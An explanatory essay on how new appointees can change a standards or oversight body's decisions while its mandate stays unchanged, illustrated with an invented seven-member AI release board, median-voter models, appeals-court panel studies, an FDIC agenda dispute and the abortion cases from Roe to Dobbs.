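# How new members can change a standards or oversight body's rules while its mandate stays fixed

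## What stays fixed and what new members can change

Standards and oversight bodies write the rules for an activity or check that others follow them. They include courts, financial regulators, vaccine advisory committees, engineering standards committees, and the newer boards and agencies that oversee artificial intelligence. Each has a mandate, which is the founding statute, charter, treaty or trust deed that sets out its purpose and powers. Amending a mandate usually takes the agreement of a legislature, several governments or a court, so it happens rarely. Membership changes far more often, as members retire, resign or finish their terms and the appointer (whoever has the right to fill the seats) picks their successors.

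A series of like-minded new members can lead a body to decide cases in ways its earlier members would have rejected, even if the wording of its mandate stays the same. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen (2010) complained that political scientists could explain how institutions begin and collapse but had few tools for explaining gradual change of this kind. Their own explanation starts with the people who interpret and enforce rules, because someone has to decide how each rule applies.

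### One sentence and seven people

In an invented example, a parliament creates a board of seven members whose single duty is to refuse release to any AI model that poses "unreasonable risk". A company that wants to release a model sends it to the board, the staff test it and report, and the members vote. The government of the day fills seats as they become vacant. The board's work has four layers, and the top one is the parliament's sentence setting out the board's duty.

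| Layer | On the seven-member board | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The sentence about "unreasonable risk" | Parliament, by amending the statute |
| Written rules made under the mandate | A rulebook of tests that every company must run before it applies | The board, by a formal vote |
| Reading of the rules | The board's working idea of what makes a risk "unreasonable" | The members, each time they decide a case |
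| Daily practice | Which models the board calls in, which reports it publishes, which tests it waives | Members, the chair and staff, often without a vote |

New members can change everything in the table except the mandate in the top row, and outsiders are less likely to notice changes further down. Rewriting the rulebook leaves a public record. A new interpretation appears in the reasons for a decision, if the board publishes them. A change in practice may leave no trace except a list of models that nobody called in.

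Mahoney and Thelen expect gradual change in the "soft spots" between a rule and its interpretation or enforcement. One of their examples, taken from the political scientist Robert Lieberman, is the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Congress nearly refused to create it in the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the compromise that passed was weak more or less by design. Officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges read the law broadly. On this account, these efforts produced one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. Officials who preferred a weak law could have used the same discretion to bring fewer cases.

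### Why one phrase supports opposite decisions

Suppose the board's staff report that a model has a 1 in 2,000 chance, over its first year, of helping someone shut down a regional power grid. They also expect the model to speed up drug trials. All seven members accept both findings. One member weighs the danger against the medical benefit and votes to release. Another cares mainly about whether the harm is reversible and votes to refuse. A third points out that models already on sale carry nearly the same danger, so this one adds little. A fourth thinks the company should have to prove the model is safe and has not done so. None of them has misread the mandate, because "unreasonable" requires a comparison but doesn't specify what to compare or who must prove what.

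"Public interest" is even looser. One member could cite it to refuse a translation model because it will put translators out of work, and another could cite it to approve the same model because it will let migrants talk to their doctors.

Better drafting helps only up to a point. Mahoney and Thelen point out that rules cannot cover every situation and that the people who write them cannot foresee how others will use them. They add that rules rest on unwritten shared assumptions, which can change, and that the people who enforce a rule are often not the people who designed it. Even an ordinary requirement that a benefit claimant be "actively seeking work" leaves an official to decide what counts as active. Jack Knight, a political scientist who also treats institutions as contests over power, assumed that such ambiguity would shrink with time or formal codification. Mahoney and Thelen think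 it is more or less permanent, because people with opposed interests keep contesting whatever is still ambiguous.

Some ambiguity is deliberate. Jorgensen and Shepsle (1994), in *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project*, imagine a clean-air bill that needs the votes of two factions. One insists on unqualified protection of the nation's air, while the other would allow some decline where the air is pristine. Neither will sign a bill that contains only its rival's language, but they can compromise, write their conflicting positions into separate parts of the statute, or leave the matter out. If they choose the contradiction over an available compromise, each faction is gambling that later interpreters will take its side, much like someone who prefers an even chance of $100 to a certain $50.

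Jorgensen and Shepsle were responding to Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, who publish jointly as "McNollgast" and had advised judges to fill gaps in a statute by reconstructing the bargain behind it. That advice fails where the lawmakers never reached a bargain. Jorgensen and Shepsle concede that most gaps may have more ordinary causes, such as the effort of drafting every detail, and they treat the proportion of each kind as an open empirical question.

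Perhaps half of the parliament wanted to ban any model that could help build a weapon, the other half wanted regulators to balance costs against benefits, and "unreasonable risk" was a phrase both could vote for. In that case, the phrase has no single true meaning, and the seven-member board could be strict or lenient and be equally faithful to its mandate. An observer can still compare how the board acts now with how it acted in the past.

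### The shift and its neighbours

A membership-driven shift occurs when a change in a body's membership changes how the body reads or applies its rules, while its mandate remains unamended. Several other processes produce similar results, and distinguishing them is useful because the remedies differ.

**Formal amendment** changes the text. The British House of Lords is a mixed case. Mahoney and Thelen describe how it went from a bastion of aristocratic interests to a significant defender of civil liberties, and new members did much to bring about that change. But they arrived through reforms of the chamber itself, which added life peers in 1958 and later drastically cut the number of hereditary peers. An earlier reform, in 1911, had already reduced the chamber's powers. Voters and newspapers could see each of these steps, while an ordinary vacancy on a board attracts much less attention.

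**Policy drift** happens when a rule stays the same while the world around it changes. In *Drift and conversion*, Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015) give the example of the US federal minimum wage, which loses value as prices rise unless Congress passes a new figure. *Litigating Policy Drift* gives another example, a $200 tax on firearms that dates from 1934. People who like the result only need to block the update. For the seven-member board, drift might occur if the rulebook exempts any model trained with less than a certain amount of computing power. As training methods improve, more capable models would qualify for the exemption, even though every member reads the rule as before.

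Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, make that last condition explicit: in policy drift, neither the formal rules nor their interpretation changes. They also admit that drift often overlaps with reinterpretation from inside. For example, if the old members would have lowered the computing threshold and the new ones decline to, the improvement in training methods and the change of members both help change the rule's effect.

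**Layering** means adding new rules on top of or beside old ones. Conservatives in several European countries could not dismantle public pensions, so they added voluntary private schemes. According to Mahoney and Thelen, they hoped the balance would shift toward the private schemes over time. A parliament could do the same to the board by passing a second statute with a fast track for medical models. If the board's new members write the fast track into the rulebook themselves, that is both layering and a membership-driven shift, because the mandate above the rulebook stays the same.

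**Conversion**, the most closely related concept, means reinterpreting an unchanged rule to serve a new purpose. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 to break up business trusts that acted "in restraint of trade". Hacker and colleagues recount how corporations then turned the act against workers by persuading federal courts that union organising was a restraint of trade.

Conversion describes what happens to a rule, whereas "membership-driven shift" names a cause. In Hacker and colleagues' account, the Sherman Act was converted through persuasion, and new judges played no part. The YMCA's history, as Mahoney and Thelen summarise it, involves both conversion and a change of membership. New leaders took over and gradually turned a mainly religious mission into a broader community one. A membership-driven shift can also fall short of conversion. New members of the seven-member board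 might keep its purpose but tolerate a 1 in 1,000 risk where their predecessors accepted no more than 1 in 10,000.

Mahoney and Thelen predict conversion where a rule leaves wide discretion and defenders of the status quo have little power to block change, and drift or layering where those defenders can block it. An appointed board complicates the prediction because defenders may be able to block changes to the statute but not to the board's membership. For example, opponents of a looser standard may have enough votes in parliament to stop any amendment of the statute but no say over who fills the next vacancy. They can then preserve the statute's wording but lose control of how the board interprets it.

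**Capture** means a body comes to serve the interests it should be regulating, however this happens. In the classic theory, small, well-organised groups bend policy to their own benefit at the expense of large, scattered ones. Spiller and Ferejohn (1992), in *The Economics and Politics of Administrative Law and Procedures*, trace this theory to the economists Mancur Olson and George Stigler. It does not easily explain the growth of health, safety and environmental regulation, which imposes heavy costs on some well-organised industries.

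Industry can capture the seven-member board by placing friendly members on it, in which case the capture is also a membership-driven shift. Capture can also happen without new members, if sitting members grow sympathetic to the companies they meet every month. Or the board may favor an industry from the start. Spiller and Ferejohn report a conjecture by the legal scholar Jonathan Macey that when one interest group dominates the making of a law, the resulting agency will serve that group. Many membership-driven shifts involve no capture. For example, a new majority with no obligation to the industry may believe that the old one was too timid or too reckless.

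### Who departs from the original deal

The American literature on government agencies has two further terms, and both use "drift" in a sense of their own. Bureaucratic drift occurs when an agency departs from the deal that its makers struck. Coalitional drift occurs when later politicians pull policy away from that deal. Kenneth Shepsle drew the distinction, first with Murray Horn in 1989 and again in a comment of 1992. (The plain word "drift" is best kept for policy drift.)

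In *The Legislative Politics of Legislative Delegation*, Postell (2019) recounts that McNollgast explained administrative procedure as a defence against wayward officials. When lawmakers require an agency to consult certain groups, or to answer their objections, they "stack the deck" so that those groups keep their influence after the coalition that passed the law has broken up. Postell reports that Horn and Shepsle replied that the coalition also worries about its own successors. It cannot bind them, but it can make its work harder to undo.

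There is some evidence that lawmakers think this way. Postell cites Dan Wood and John Bohte, who studied 141 agencies that Congress created between 1879 and 1988 and concluded that Congress chose designs that would make policy hard to change later. *Delegation and Discretion in Anticipation of Coalitional Drift* (2009), a study of US trade laws from 1890 to 1990, also reports strong evidence that legislators consider expected changes of government when deciding how much discretion to give an agency. It is less clear whether these precautions work. Postell thinks the research mostly supports McNollgast but notes exceptions, such as a federal health agency that responded more to physicians than to the Medicare patients its procedures favoured.

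New members can cause either bureaucratic or coalitional drift. Suppose a cautious parliament founded the seven-member board, and a government that wants faster releases then wins an election and fills the vacancies with people who agree. This is coalitional drift because a later coalition caused the change, though it looks like bureaucratic drift because the board is departing from the founders' deal. The new government changed the board through appointments and never had to find the votes for a new statute. If the board had chosen its own replacements, the same change could have happened without any politician's help.

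The founders also face a trade-off between the two dangers, because a board that answers quickly to elected politicians is less likely to pursue its own aims but more likely to adopt those of the next government.

### A test with three parts

To call a change a membership-driven shift, an observer needs to establish three things:

1. The text of the mandate is the same as before.
2. The members are different.
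3. The old members would have decided the same case otherwise.

The House of Lords fails the requirement about the text. The account of the Sherman Act above gives no evidence of a change in members. The requirement that the old members would have decided the same case differently matters most, and it is the hardest to establish because it concerns a vote that never took place. "The same case" has to mean the same model, the same staff report and the same knowledge of the world. If the new board refuses more models than the old one did, the reason may be that models have become more dangerous, and the old members would have refused them too. A change in the kinds of cases that reach the board could have the same effect. The YMCA is an uncertain example because its new leaders took over while society was growing more secular, and the old leaders might have had to move in the same direction.

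Sitting members who change their minds are a borderline case. If the original seven approve models freely for two years, then become strict after reading about a serious accident, their decisions change while the text stays the same. This is not a shift as defined here, because nobody has joined or left. It is conversion if they have put the rule to a new purpose, and otherwise just learning. If instead one seat changes hands and the newcomer persuades three colleagues to be strict, the change does count as a shift, provided that the old seven would have kept approving models freely. A newcomer's influence can therefore be larger than their single vote.

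Cases where new members follow an outside instruction are harder to classify. For example, a minister appoints four people, then phones to tell them which models to approve, and they comply. Motive is not part of the test, so their obedience does not disqualify the case. If the old members would have ignored the same call, the change of members made the difference, and this is a membership-driven shift and quite possibly also coalitional drift or capture. If they would have complied too, the outcome is due to the instruction rather than the appointments. If the minister has legal power to issue binding directions, a new direction is a new written rule, and the observer should ask who changed the rule before asking who sits on the board.

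## How one appointment can change a board's decisions

Most boards decide by majority vote, so a newcomer's own vote matters only when it changes which side has the majority. In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black worked out whose view a majority will follow. He assumed that the options lie along a single scale, say from strict to lenient. He also assumed that each voter has a favourite point on it and likes an option less the further it lies from that point in either direction, a pattern economists call "single-peaked" preferences. Under these conditions, the median voter's favourite beats every alternative. This result is usually called the median voter theorem, and *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) describes it as celebrated.

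The median member's favourite option beats any more lenient one because the median member and everyone stricter vote for it, and together they are a majority. It also beats any stricter option, because the median member and everyone more lenient vote for it.

### The seven-member board in numbers

Suppose the seven members of the invented AI board now judge every model only by the staff's estimate of the chance that it will cause a serious accident in its first year. The highest risks the members will accept are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 per cent. A model needs four votes to be released. A model with an estimated risk of 1 per cent gets four, from the members with limits of 1, 2, 3 and 5 per cent, while a model at 1.5 per cent gets three and is not released. The board's limit is therefore 1 per cent, the same as the median member's.

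A government that wants faster releases then starts filling vacancies with people who would accept 5 per cent.

| Change of members | Limits afterwards | Board's limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, **1**, 2, 3, 5 | 1 |
| A 5 replaces the 0.1 | 0.2, 0.5, 1, **2**, 3, 5, 5 | 2 |
| Another 5 then replaces the 0.2 | 0.5, 1, 2, **3**, 5, 5, 5 | 3 |
| Another 5 then replaces the 0.5 | 1, 2, 3, **5**, 5, 5, 5 | 5 |
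| From the original board, a 5 replaces only the 3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, **1**, 2, 5, 5 | 1 |

Three appointments make the member who used to be in the middle the strictest on the board. They also raise the risk that the board will tolerate fivefold, although the statutory standard is still "unreasonable risk".

Replacing the member who favors a limit of 3 with one who favors 5 changes nothing because both are on the lenient side of the median. An appointer therefore gains more when an opponent retires than when an ally does. A government that wanted a stricter board would gain nothing if the member who favors 0.1 left, but it could lower the limit to 0.5 by giving any of the four more lenient seats to someone strict.

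Appointers can't count on getting a vacancy that lets them change a board's decisions. *Presidential Power over Supreme Court Decisions*, a study in the journal Public Choice, calculated how far each US president from 1946 to 2001 could influence the Court through appointments. It found that four of nine presidents could affect the direction of more than a quarter of the Court's decisions for a sustained period. Presidents' influence differs partly because of how fast seats fall vacant, which depends on the terms of office.

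### How far one appointment can reach

Krehbiel (2007), in *Supreme Court Appointments as a Move-the-Median Game*, turned this logic into a model of appointments to courts and regulatory agencies. When a seat falls vacant, the executive names a candidate, and a second body accepts or rejects the choice. The model strictly limits how far one appointment can move the median. Cameron and Kastellec (2016), in *Are Supreme Court Nominations a Move-the-Median Game?*, state this limit for the nine justices of the US Supreme Court. If the old justices are ranked from liberal to conservative, the new median can only be the old fourth, fifth or sixth justice, or the newcomer if the newcomer ranks between the fourth and the sixth.

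Suppose a board's seven members are ranked from lowest limit to highest, and the third, fourth and fifth have limits of 0.5, 1 and 2. These three determine how far one appointment can move the board's limit. It cannot rise above 2, even if the new member would accept any risk. If someone with a limit of 1.5 replaced the member with a limit of 0.1, the newcomer would become the median, and the board's limit would rise from 1 to 1.5.

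How much protection this gives depends on how far apart the members nearest the middle are. If the seven limits were 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 1, 5, 5 and 5, replacing one of the strict members with someone who preferred 5 would move the board's limit from 1 to 5. A single appointment tends to change the limit less on a board with several members near the middle than on a polarised board like this one.

The bound also means that many candidates have the same immediate effect. For the 0.1 seat, someone at 2.5 and someone at 5 both give a board limit of 2. But if another 5 replaces the 0.2 at the next vacancy, the limit rises to 3 if the first newcomer was a 5, and only to 2.5 if the first was a 2.5. Cameron and Kastellec give this as one reason for presidents and senators to care about a candidate's own views even when the median doesn't change, since a member far from the median now may become the median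 after later appointments.

### When a second body must agree

US presidents need the Senate's consent to appoint a justice, and many other appointers also need someone's approval. The effect of that veto depends on what happens to policy after a rejection. Krehbiel assumed that policy stays where the old median member left it. The seven-member board shows why this is reasonable. If its rulebook contains the 1 per cent limit, the six remaining members do not have four votes to raise or lower it, whichever seat is empty.

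The political scientists Bryon Moraski and Charles Shipan published an earlier version of the model in 1999. As Cameron and Kastellec describe it, senators in that version consider only where the new median will be. Suppose a parliamentary committee must confirm members of the AI board, the 0.1 seat is empty, and the government would like a limit of 5. If the committee's own ideal limit is 1 or lower, it will refuse anyone who would raise the board's limit, so the government's best option is a candidate at 1. If the committee's ideal is 1.3, it likes 1.6 as well as 1, since each is 0.3 away. The government can then name someone at 1.6, who becomes the median. If the committee's ideal is 1.5 or higher, it will accept a limit of 2, so the government can name someone at 5 and get the largest shift that one seat allows.

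Krehbiel's senators instead compare the candidate's own position with the old median. The two versions give different results for vacancies on the appointer's own side. When the member at 3 leaves, a committee in Moraski and Shipan's version will accept a candidate at 5, since the board's limit remains 1. A committee in Krehbiel's version with an ideal of 1.3 will refuse anyone above 1.6, which stops a lenient bloc from building up before it affects decisions.

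Evidence is mixed on whether real confirming bodies behave in either way. Krehbiel tested the model on about four decades of Supreme Court appointments and reported strong support for its two distinctive hypotheses, which concern how the Court moves after an appointment. Cameron and Kastellec instead examined whom presidents chose and how senators voted in all 46 nominations from 1937 to 2010. They placed presidents, senators, justices and candidates on common scales and found very little support for any version of the theory.

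Senators were far more accommodating than the theory predicts. When a nominee would have moved the Court's median away from a senator, that senator still voted yes more often than no, by over three to one on one scale and two to one on the other. In nearly a third of nominations, the Senate confirmed someone it should have rejected under every version of the theory. Presidents made mistakes too. On one of the scales, eight nominees were on the opposite side of the old median from the president who chose them. Roosevelt, Truman and Eisenhower made all eight of these choices, and the famous cases are Eisenhower's nominations of Earl Warren and William Brennan.

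Candidates have no prior voting record on the Court, so Cameron and Kastellec had to estimate their views from newspaper editorials, and some of the misses may be measurement errors. But the misses fall heavily in one direction. Cameron and Kastellec also cite work by Anderson, Cottrell and Shipan, who found that the median justice moved toward the president even after nominations where the Senate should have prevented it. These findings don't affect the limit on a single appointment's effect, which follows from arithmetic. They do suggest that the veto has constrained appointments much less than the models imply, at least in the US Senate.

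### Several issues at once

Black's theorem applies only when members' positions fall along a single scale, and real disagreements often involve more than one. The members who split over the power-grid model were each weighing something different, so nobody could rank their positions from strict to lenient.

If a board votes on each issue separately, each issue has its own median member. Lauderdale and Clark (2012), in *The Supreme Court's Many Median Justices*, argue that this is true of the US Supreme Court, where a justice's preferences vary considerably from one area of law to another. One appointment can therefore change the outcome on one issue but not on another. Suppose the seven members would let companies keep test results secret for at most 0, 10, 20, 30, 60, 90 and 180 days, and the member who favours 10 days is the one who favours the 3 per cent risk limit. If a newcomer who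 accepts 5 per cent and 180 days replaces that member, the risk limit stays at 1 per cent, but the secrecy period doubles from 30 days to 60.

Caplin and Nalebuff point out that Black's result does not extend to options that differ in more than one dimension, so when the board bundles issues into one vote, there may be no option that beats all the others. For example, the board might have three draft rulebooks, A, B and C, each combining a risk limit with a secrecy period. Three members rank them A, B, C; two rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by five votes to two, B beats C by five to two, and C beats A by four to three.

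Whoever sets the order of voting can now choose the winner. A chair who wants C puts A against B first, and then puts C against the winner, A. Draft C wins even though only two of the seven members rank it first. A single appointment can end the cycle. If someone who ranks A first replaces one of C's two supporters, A has four first preferences and beats every other draft.

A higher voting threshold can also restore stability. Caplin and Nalebuff give conditions on the spread of voters' views under which nothing can beat the average voter's favourite if a challenger needs 64 per cent of the vote. A board of seven need not meet those conditions, but a similar threshold of five votes does settle this example, because C's four votes no longer suffice to displace A. (Supermajority rules have other effects on new members as well.)

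### How colleagues temper a majority

The discussion so far assumes that each member votes on a fixed view, but real members also talk to each other. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the US federal courts of appeals, which assign judges to three-member panels at random, so panels of different political makeup see similar cases.

Sunstein, Ellman and Schkade (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, studied areas where they expected politics to matter, such as affirmative action, sex discrimination and environmental regulation. They used the party of the appointing president as a proxy for a judge's views. Cohen (2024), in *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, assembled a far broader set of about 670,000 cases from 1985 to 2020. In most of them, one side appeared weaker, such as a prisoner, an immigrant or an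 individual suing a company, and Cohen counted how often the panel ruled for that side.

| Presidents who appointed the panel | Liberal rulings (Sunstein and colleagues) | Rulings for the weaker party (Cohen) |
|---|---|---|
| Three Democratic appointees | 61% | 20% |
| Two Democratic, one Republican | 50% | 17% |
| One Democratic, two Republican | 39% | 16% |
| Three Republican appointees | 34% | 15% |

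If votes alone decided cases and each party's appointees were all alike, the rate would jump only once, between the second row and the third, where the majority switches parties. That step accounts for only 11 of the 27 points in Sunstein and colleagues' figures and one of the five in Cohen's. The rest comes from adding or removing a judge whom the other two could outvote. Appointees of the same party differ, so some of the remainder may reflect a change in the median judge. But Sunstein and colleagues also found that the party that appointed a judge's two colleagues predicted that judge's vote at least as well as the party that appointed the judge.

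A majority may move toward a lone judge's view because that judge persuades them, because they want to keep good relations, or because they fear a dissent that exposes a weak reading of the law, which Sunstein and colleagues call the whistleblower effect. Lone judges also give in, often signing an opinion because a dissent isn't worth the trouble. The voting data cannot separate persuasion from politeness. When all three judges lean the same way, they also seem to push each other further in that direction, as like-minded groups do in many psychology experiments.

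Counting dissents is a poor way to detect the influence of new members, because three judges can agree on an outcome that three others would have unanimously rejected. Harry Edwards and Patricia Wald, two former chief judges of the appeals court in Washington, long cited the rarity of dissent as evidence that politics has little to do with most appeals. About 97 per cent of the decisions in Cohen's data are unanimous, but the results of those decisions still varied with the panel's makeup.

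The effect doesn't appear in every area of law. Sunstein and colleagues found no difference between Republican and Democratic appointees in criminal appeals, disputes over government takings of property, or challenges to Congress's power over commerce. In abortion and death penalty cases, the two groups voted differently, but the other judges on the panel didn't affect how a judge voted, apparently because judges held their convictions too firmly. In both studies, a lone Republican appointee moderated two Democratic colleagues more than a lone Democratic appointee moderated two Republicans.

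On the seven-member board, the last strict member may therefore matter even after losing every vote. Once the limits are 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5 and 5, replacing the 1 with another 5 leaves the formal limit at 5 but removes the member most likely to object. The effect is probably smaller than on an appeals panel, because one member in seven is easier to ignore than one in three, and a dissent is less of a threat when no higher court will read it.

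A newcomer who lacks a majority can also change a decision by influencing other members. Miller and Curry (2017), in *Small-Group Dynamics, Ideology, and Decision Making on the US Courts of Appeals*, found that judges sitting with a specialist in the relevant area of law tend to vote in line with the specialist's ideological position. Suppose the new member who favors a limit of 5, and replaces the member at 0.1, is the board's only expert on cyberattacks and persuades the member at 1 to accept 3. The members' limits are then 0.2, 0.5, 2, 3, 3, 5 and 5, and the board's limit is 3. One appointment has moved the board's limit past the next member's, which the bound rules out only if sitting members keep their views.

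### Who decides what comes to a vote

Black assumed that the committee votes on each motion against every other, as Vlek notes in the lecture slides *Duncan Black*. In practice, somebody chooses which questions the members vote on.

Sometimes a minority has that right by rule. Four of the nine US Supreme Court justices can take up a case, and Sasso and Judd (2020) model the effects of this rule in *Case Selection and Supreme Court Pivots*. If the AI board reopens an old decision whenever three members ask, the third and fifth members in the ranking become gatekeepers, because each is the least eager of the three on their side to reopen it. Suppose a member at 5 replaces the member at 2. The median is still 1, but the fifth-ranked member's limit rises from 2 to 3. In Sasso and Judd's model, a more extreme gatekeeper agrees to hear a wider range of cases that the other side had settled, and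 the rulings split the court more closely. The AI board would start revisiting strict precedents that the old members had left alone.

Extreme appointments can also backfire. In the same model, all the judges on the winning side influence what the ruling says. A very extreme newcomer may move rulings so far that the gatekeeper prefers to keep the old precedent, and the court hears fewer cases. Sasso and Judd's model is theoretical and they don't test it on data, but it qualifies the claim that swapping a 3 for a 5 changes nothing. The limit stays the same, but the conditions that the lenient members write into an approval may loosen. According to Not Another Politics Podcast's *Is the Median Justice Running the Supreme Court?* (2026), Kastellec now argues that the median of the majority coalition often holds the power, and such a swap could move that median.

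A chair can have a lot of control over a board's agenda. In late 2021, three Democratic appointees held a majority on the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits. The chair, Jelena McWilliams, was the only Republican. The three wanted to ask for public comments on the rules for bank mergers, but McWilliams would not put the request on the agenda. One of the three, Rohit Chopra, wrote that December in *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra* (2021) that the agency's general counsel took the view that members had no power to make sure the board discussed an item. Chopra then called a written vote, which the agency's governing documents allowed. American Banker's *FDIC board members spar publicly as rift deepens* reported that all three voted to issue the request and that the agency refused to acknowledge the vote.

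McWilliams resigned soon afterwards. In July 2022 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2022) concluded that an FDIC chair cannot stop a majority of the board from bringing items to a vote. S&P Global noted that such opinions are only advisory for independent agencies, and that the regulator of US credit unions also had a chair from the minority party at the time. So the majority had the better legal argument, but a chair backed by the agency's lawyers could still delay a vote.

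A chair's power to keep an item off the agenda depends on what happens when the board doesn't vote. If companies must wait for the AI board's approval, a strict chair can keep a model off the market even when four colleagues would approve it. A lenient chair can let a dangerous model through by never scheduling a vote on it if companies may go ahead unless the board objects. In both cases the chair can block the majority but cannot make it adopt a new rule.

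Much of a board's work never comes up for a vote, and in that work the chair's influence over staff can change results as well as delay them. Suppose the testing team puts a model's risk at 1.2 per cent, so the original board would refuse it by four votes to three. The chair then appoints a new head of testing, who assumes that customers will switch on the model's optional safety features, and the estimate falls to 0.8 per cent. The board now approves the model by four votes to three, although neither its members nor their limits have changed.

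Staff who stay on from an earlier period can frustrate a new majority in the same way. After the three lenient appointments the board's limit is 5 per cent, but if a cautious team estimates a risk at 6 per cent where others would estimate 3, the result will still be a refusal. Members can question an estimate or order a second one if the report reaches them, but not if staff waive a test under delegated powers and the chair sees no need to mention it.

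## Choosing members for their philosophy

The median calculation assumes that each candidate's position is known. Appointers have to guess how someone will vote for years to come, often on questions that have not yet come up. In 2005 President George W. Bush relied on personal acquaintance when he nominated Harriet Miers, his White House counsel and close friend, to the US Supreme Court. Epstein and Posner (2016), in *Supreme Court Justices' Loyalty to the President*, recount that conservatives accused him of cronyism because Miers had no established record as a legal conservative, and that he withdrew her name. He then chose Samuel Alito, an appeals court judge whom newspapers on the left and right expected to be reliably conservative. In 2022 Alito wrote the opinion that ended the constitutional right to abortion.

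### What loyalty leaves unanswered

Loyalty influences votes. Epstein and Posner studied Supreme Court cases from 1937 to 2014 in which the president had a stake. Justices sided with the government more often while the president who had appointed them was in office than under later presidents, including those of the same party. ABA Journal's *How 'loyalty effect' plays out among Supreme Court justices* reports that they sided with the government about 65 per cent of the time under the appointing president, and that Democratic appointees account for the effect. But this loyalty is to a person, so it loses its force when that person leaves office. A power to dismiss members, the issue in Trump v. Slaughter, can make them more obedient, but only to whoever holds that power at the time.

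Suppose the minister who fills seats on the AI board appoints an old friend and a stranger who believes that companies must prove their models safe. Three years later, a company asks to release a model that trains its own successors, which nobody foresaw when the two joined. The friend needs to find out what the minister wants, but the minister may have lost office by then. The stranger already knows to refuse until the company shows that the successors will be safe too.

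A member chosen for their philosophy can also publish it as the reason for a decision. Colleagues can agree with a rule about who must prove what, and later members can cite it, whereas "the minister prefers it" is useless as a stated reason. The philosophy need not belong to a political party. Accounting standard setters, for example, disagree about whether companies should value assets at their original cost or at their current selling price.

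### Partisan entrenchment

Balkin and Levinson's *Understanding the Constitutional Revolution* (2001) puts this kind of selection at the centre of a theory of constitutional change. A party that wins the presidency appoints judges who share its understanding of the constitution. Federal judges serve for life, so they go on applying that understanding long after the party has lost power. John Marshall, an early chief justice, continued to uphold the Federalist Party's principles after the party had disbanded. Balkin and Levinson call this "partisan entrenchment". Justices at the time served about 18 years on average, and Balkin and Levinson compare them to senators with 18-year terms who never face re-election.

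The amount of change depends on how many seats the party fills, how quickly, and how coherent its ideas are. The Senate also matters, because each new justice reflects the balance of political forces at confirmation. When a party gets a majority with a shared philosophy, the majority's decisions build on one another. In 1996 five conservative justices held that states were immune from damages claims under federal laws that rested on Congress's power over commerce. In 1999 they extended the immunity to cases in state courts. In 2001, in Board of Trustees v. Garrett, they ruled that state employees could not claim damages for disability discrimination under federal law. Balkin and Levinson believe that result would have been unthinkable only a few years earlier.

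Balkin and Levinson call a struggle over principles and values "high politics" and a struggle over who holds power "low politics". Their example of low politics is Bush v. Gore, in which five Supreme Court justices stopped the Florida recount in December 2000 and so made George W. Bush president. Balkin and Levinson argue that these justices were the least likely to expand equal-protection rights in voting, yet did so in this case. They also doubt that the five would have intervened if Al Gore had been leading by 537 votes.

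Balkin and Levinson detested both decisions and admit that nobody can know the justices' motives, but their thought experiment is still useful. The AI board's lenient members are practising high politics if they would approve a risky model from any company. If they would approve it only from a company that supports the government, they are practising low politics, and their stated reasons will not predict their next vote.

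A shared philosophy predicts votes only on the questions it covers. Franklin Roosevelt appointed Hugo Black, Stanley Reed, Felix Frankfurter, William Douglas and Frank Murphy between 1937 and 1940, largely so that they would uphold his New Deal economic programme, and all five did. When the Court turned to civil liberties, they became bitterly divided.

### Abortion law from Roe to Dobbs

The Fourteenth Amendment, adopted in 1868, forbids states from depriving anyone of "liberty" without due process of law. It doesn't mention abortion. Over 49 years, the Supreme Court read a right to abortion into that word, narrowed the right, and then removed it.

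| Decision | Result | Vote | Who appointed the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe v. Wade (1973) | Established the right | 7–2 | Republicans five, Democrats two |
| Planned Parenthood v. Casey (1992) | Kept the right until a fetus could survive outside the womb, but allowed more regulation | 5–4 | Republicans five |
| Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization (2022) | Overruled Roe and Casey | 5–4 | Republicans five |

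The Dobbs vote is often given as 6–3 because Chief Justice John Roberts agreed that Mississippi could ban most abortions after 15 weeks, but he did not vote to overrule Roe.

President Donald Trump appointed three Supreme Court justices between 2017 and 2020. Their effect is easy to count if we assume that the justices who took part in Dobbs would have voted the same way earlier, and that those who had left the Court would have kept to their positions on the bench.

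| Change of members | Votes to overrule Roe |
|---|---|
| None (the Court at the start of 2016) | 3 |
| Neil Gorsuch replaces Antonin Scalia, 2017 | 3 |
| Brett Kavanaugh replaces Anthony Kennedy, 2018 | 4 |
| Amy Coney Barrett replaces Ruth Bader Ginsburg, 2020 | 5 |

Gorsuch's arrival did not change the balance on abortion, because Scalia, whom he replaced, had voted to overrule Roe in Casey. The other two appointments each replaced a justice who had voted to uphold abortion rights with one who voted to overrule Roe. Few real shifts can be attributed so clearly to a change in members. The Constitution's text was the same, and the departing justices had all made their views on abortion rights plain, so there is little doubt about how the old Court would have voted.

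### Why Roe lasted so long

If appointments drive constitutional law, the Supreme Court should have overruled Roe v. Wade much sooner than it did. Lederman (2018), in *The Vicious Entrenchment Cycle*, dates the end of the last majority of Democratic appointees to May 1969. Republican presidents then made every appointment until 1992, ten in all. When the Court declined to overrule Roe in Planned Parenthood v. Casey that year, eight of the nine justices were Republican appointees, and Byron White, the only Democratic one, voted to overrule it. Balkin conceded in a blog post, *Roe and Partisan Entrenchment* (2008), that his theory of partisan entrenchment did not seem to explain this very well.

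He had already offered several answers in *Thoughts on Roe v. Wade, Part II* (2003). When Richard Nixon was choosing justices, the Republican Party had a large moderate wing and opponents of abortion did not yet dominate it. Democrats controlled the Senate for much of the period. They rejected two of Nixon's nominees before he turned to Harry Blackmun, who wrote Roe, and they rejected Robert Bork in 1987 before Ronald Reagan settled on Kennedy. Bork was a public critic of Roe, and Casey would probably have been decided the other way if he had held Kennedy's seat.

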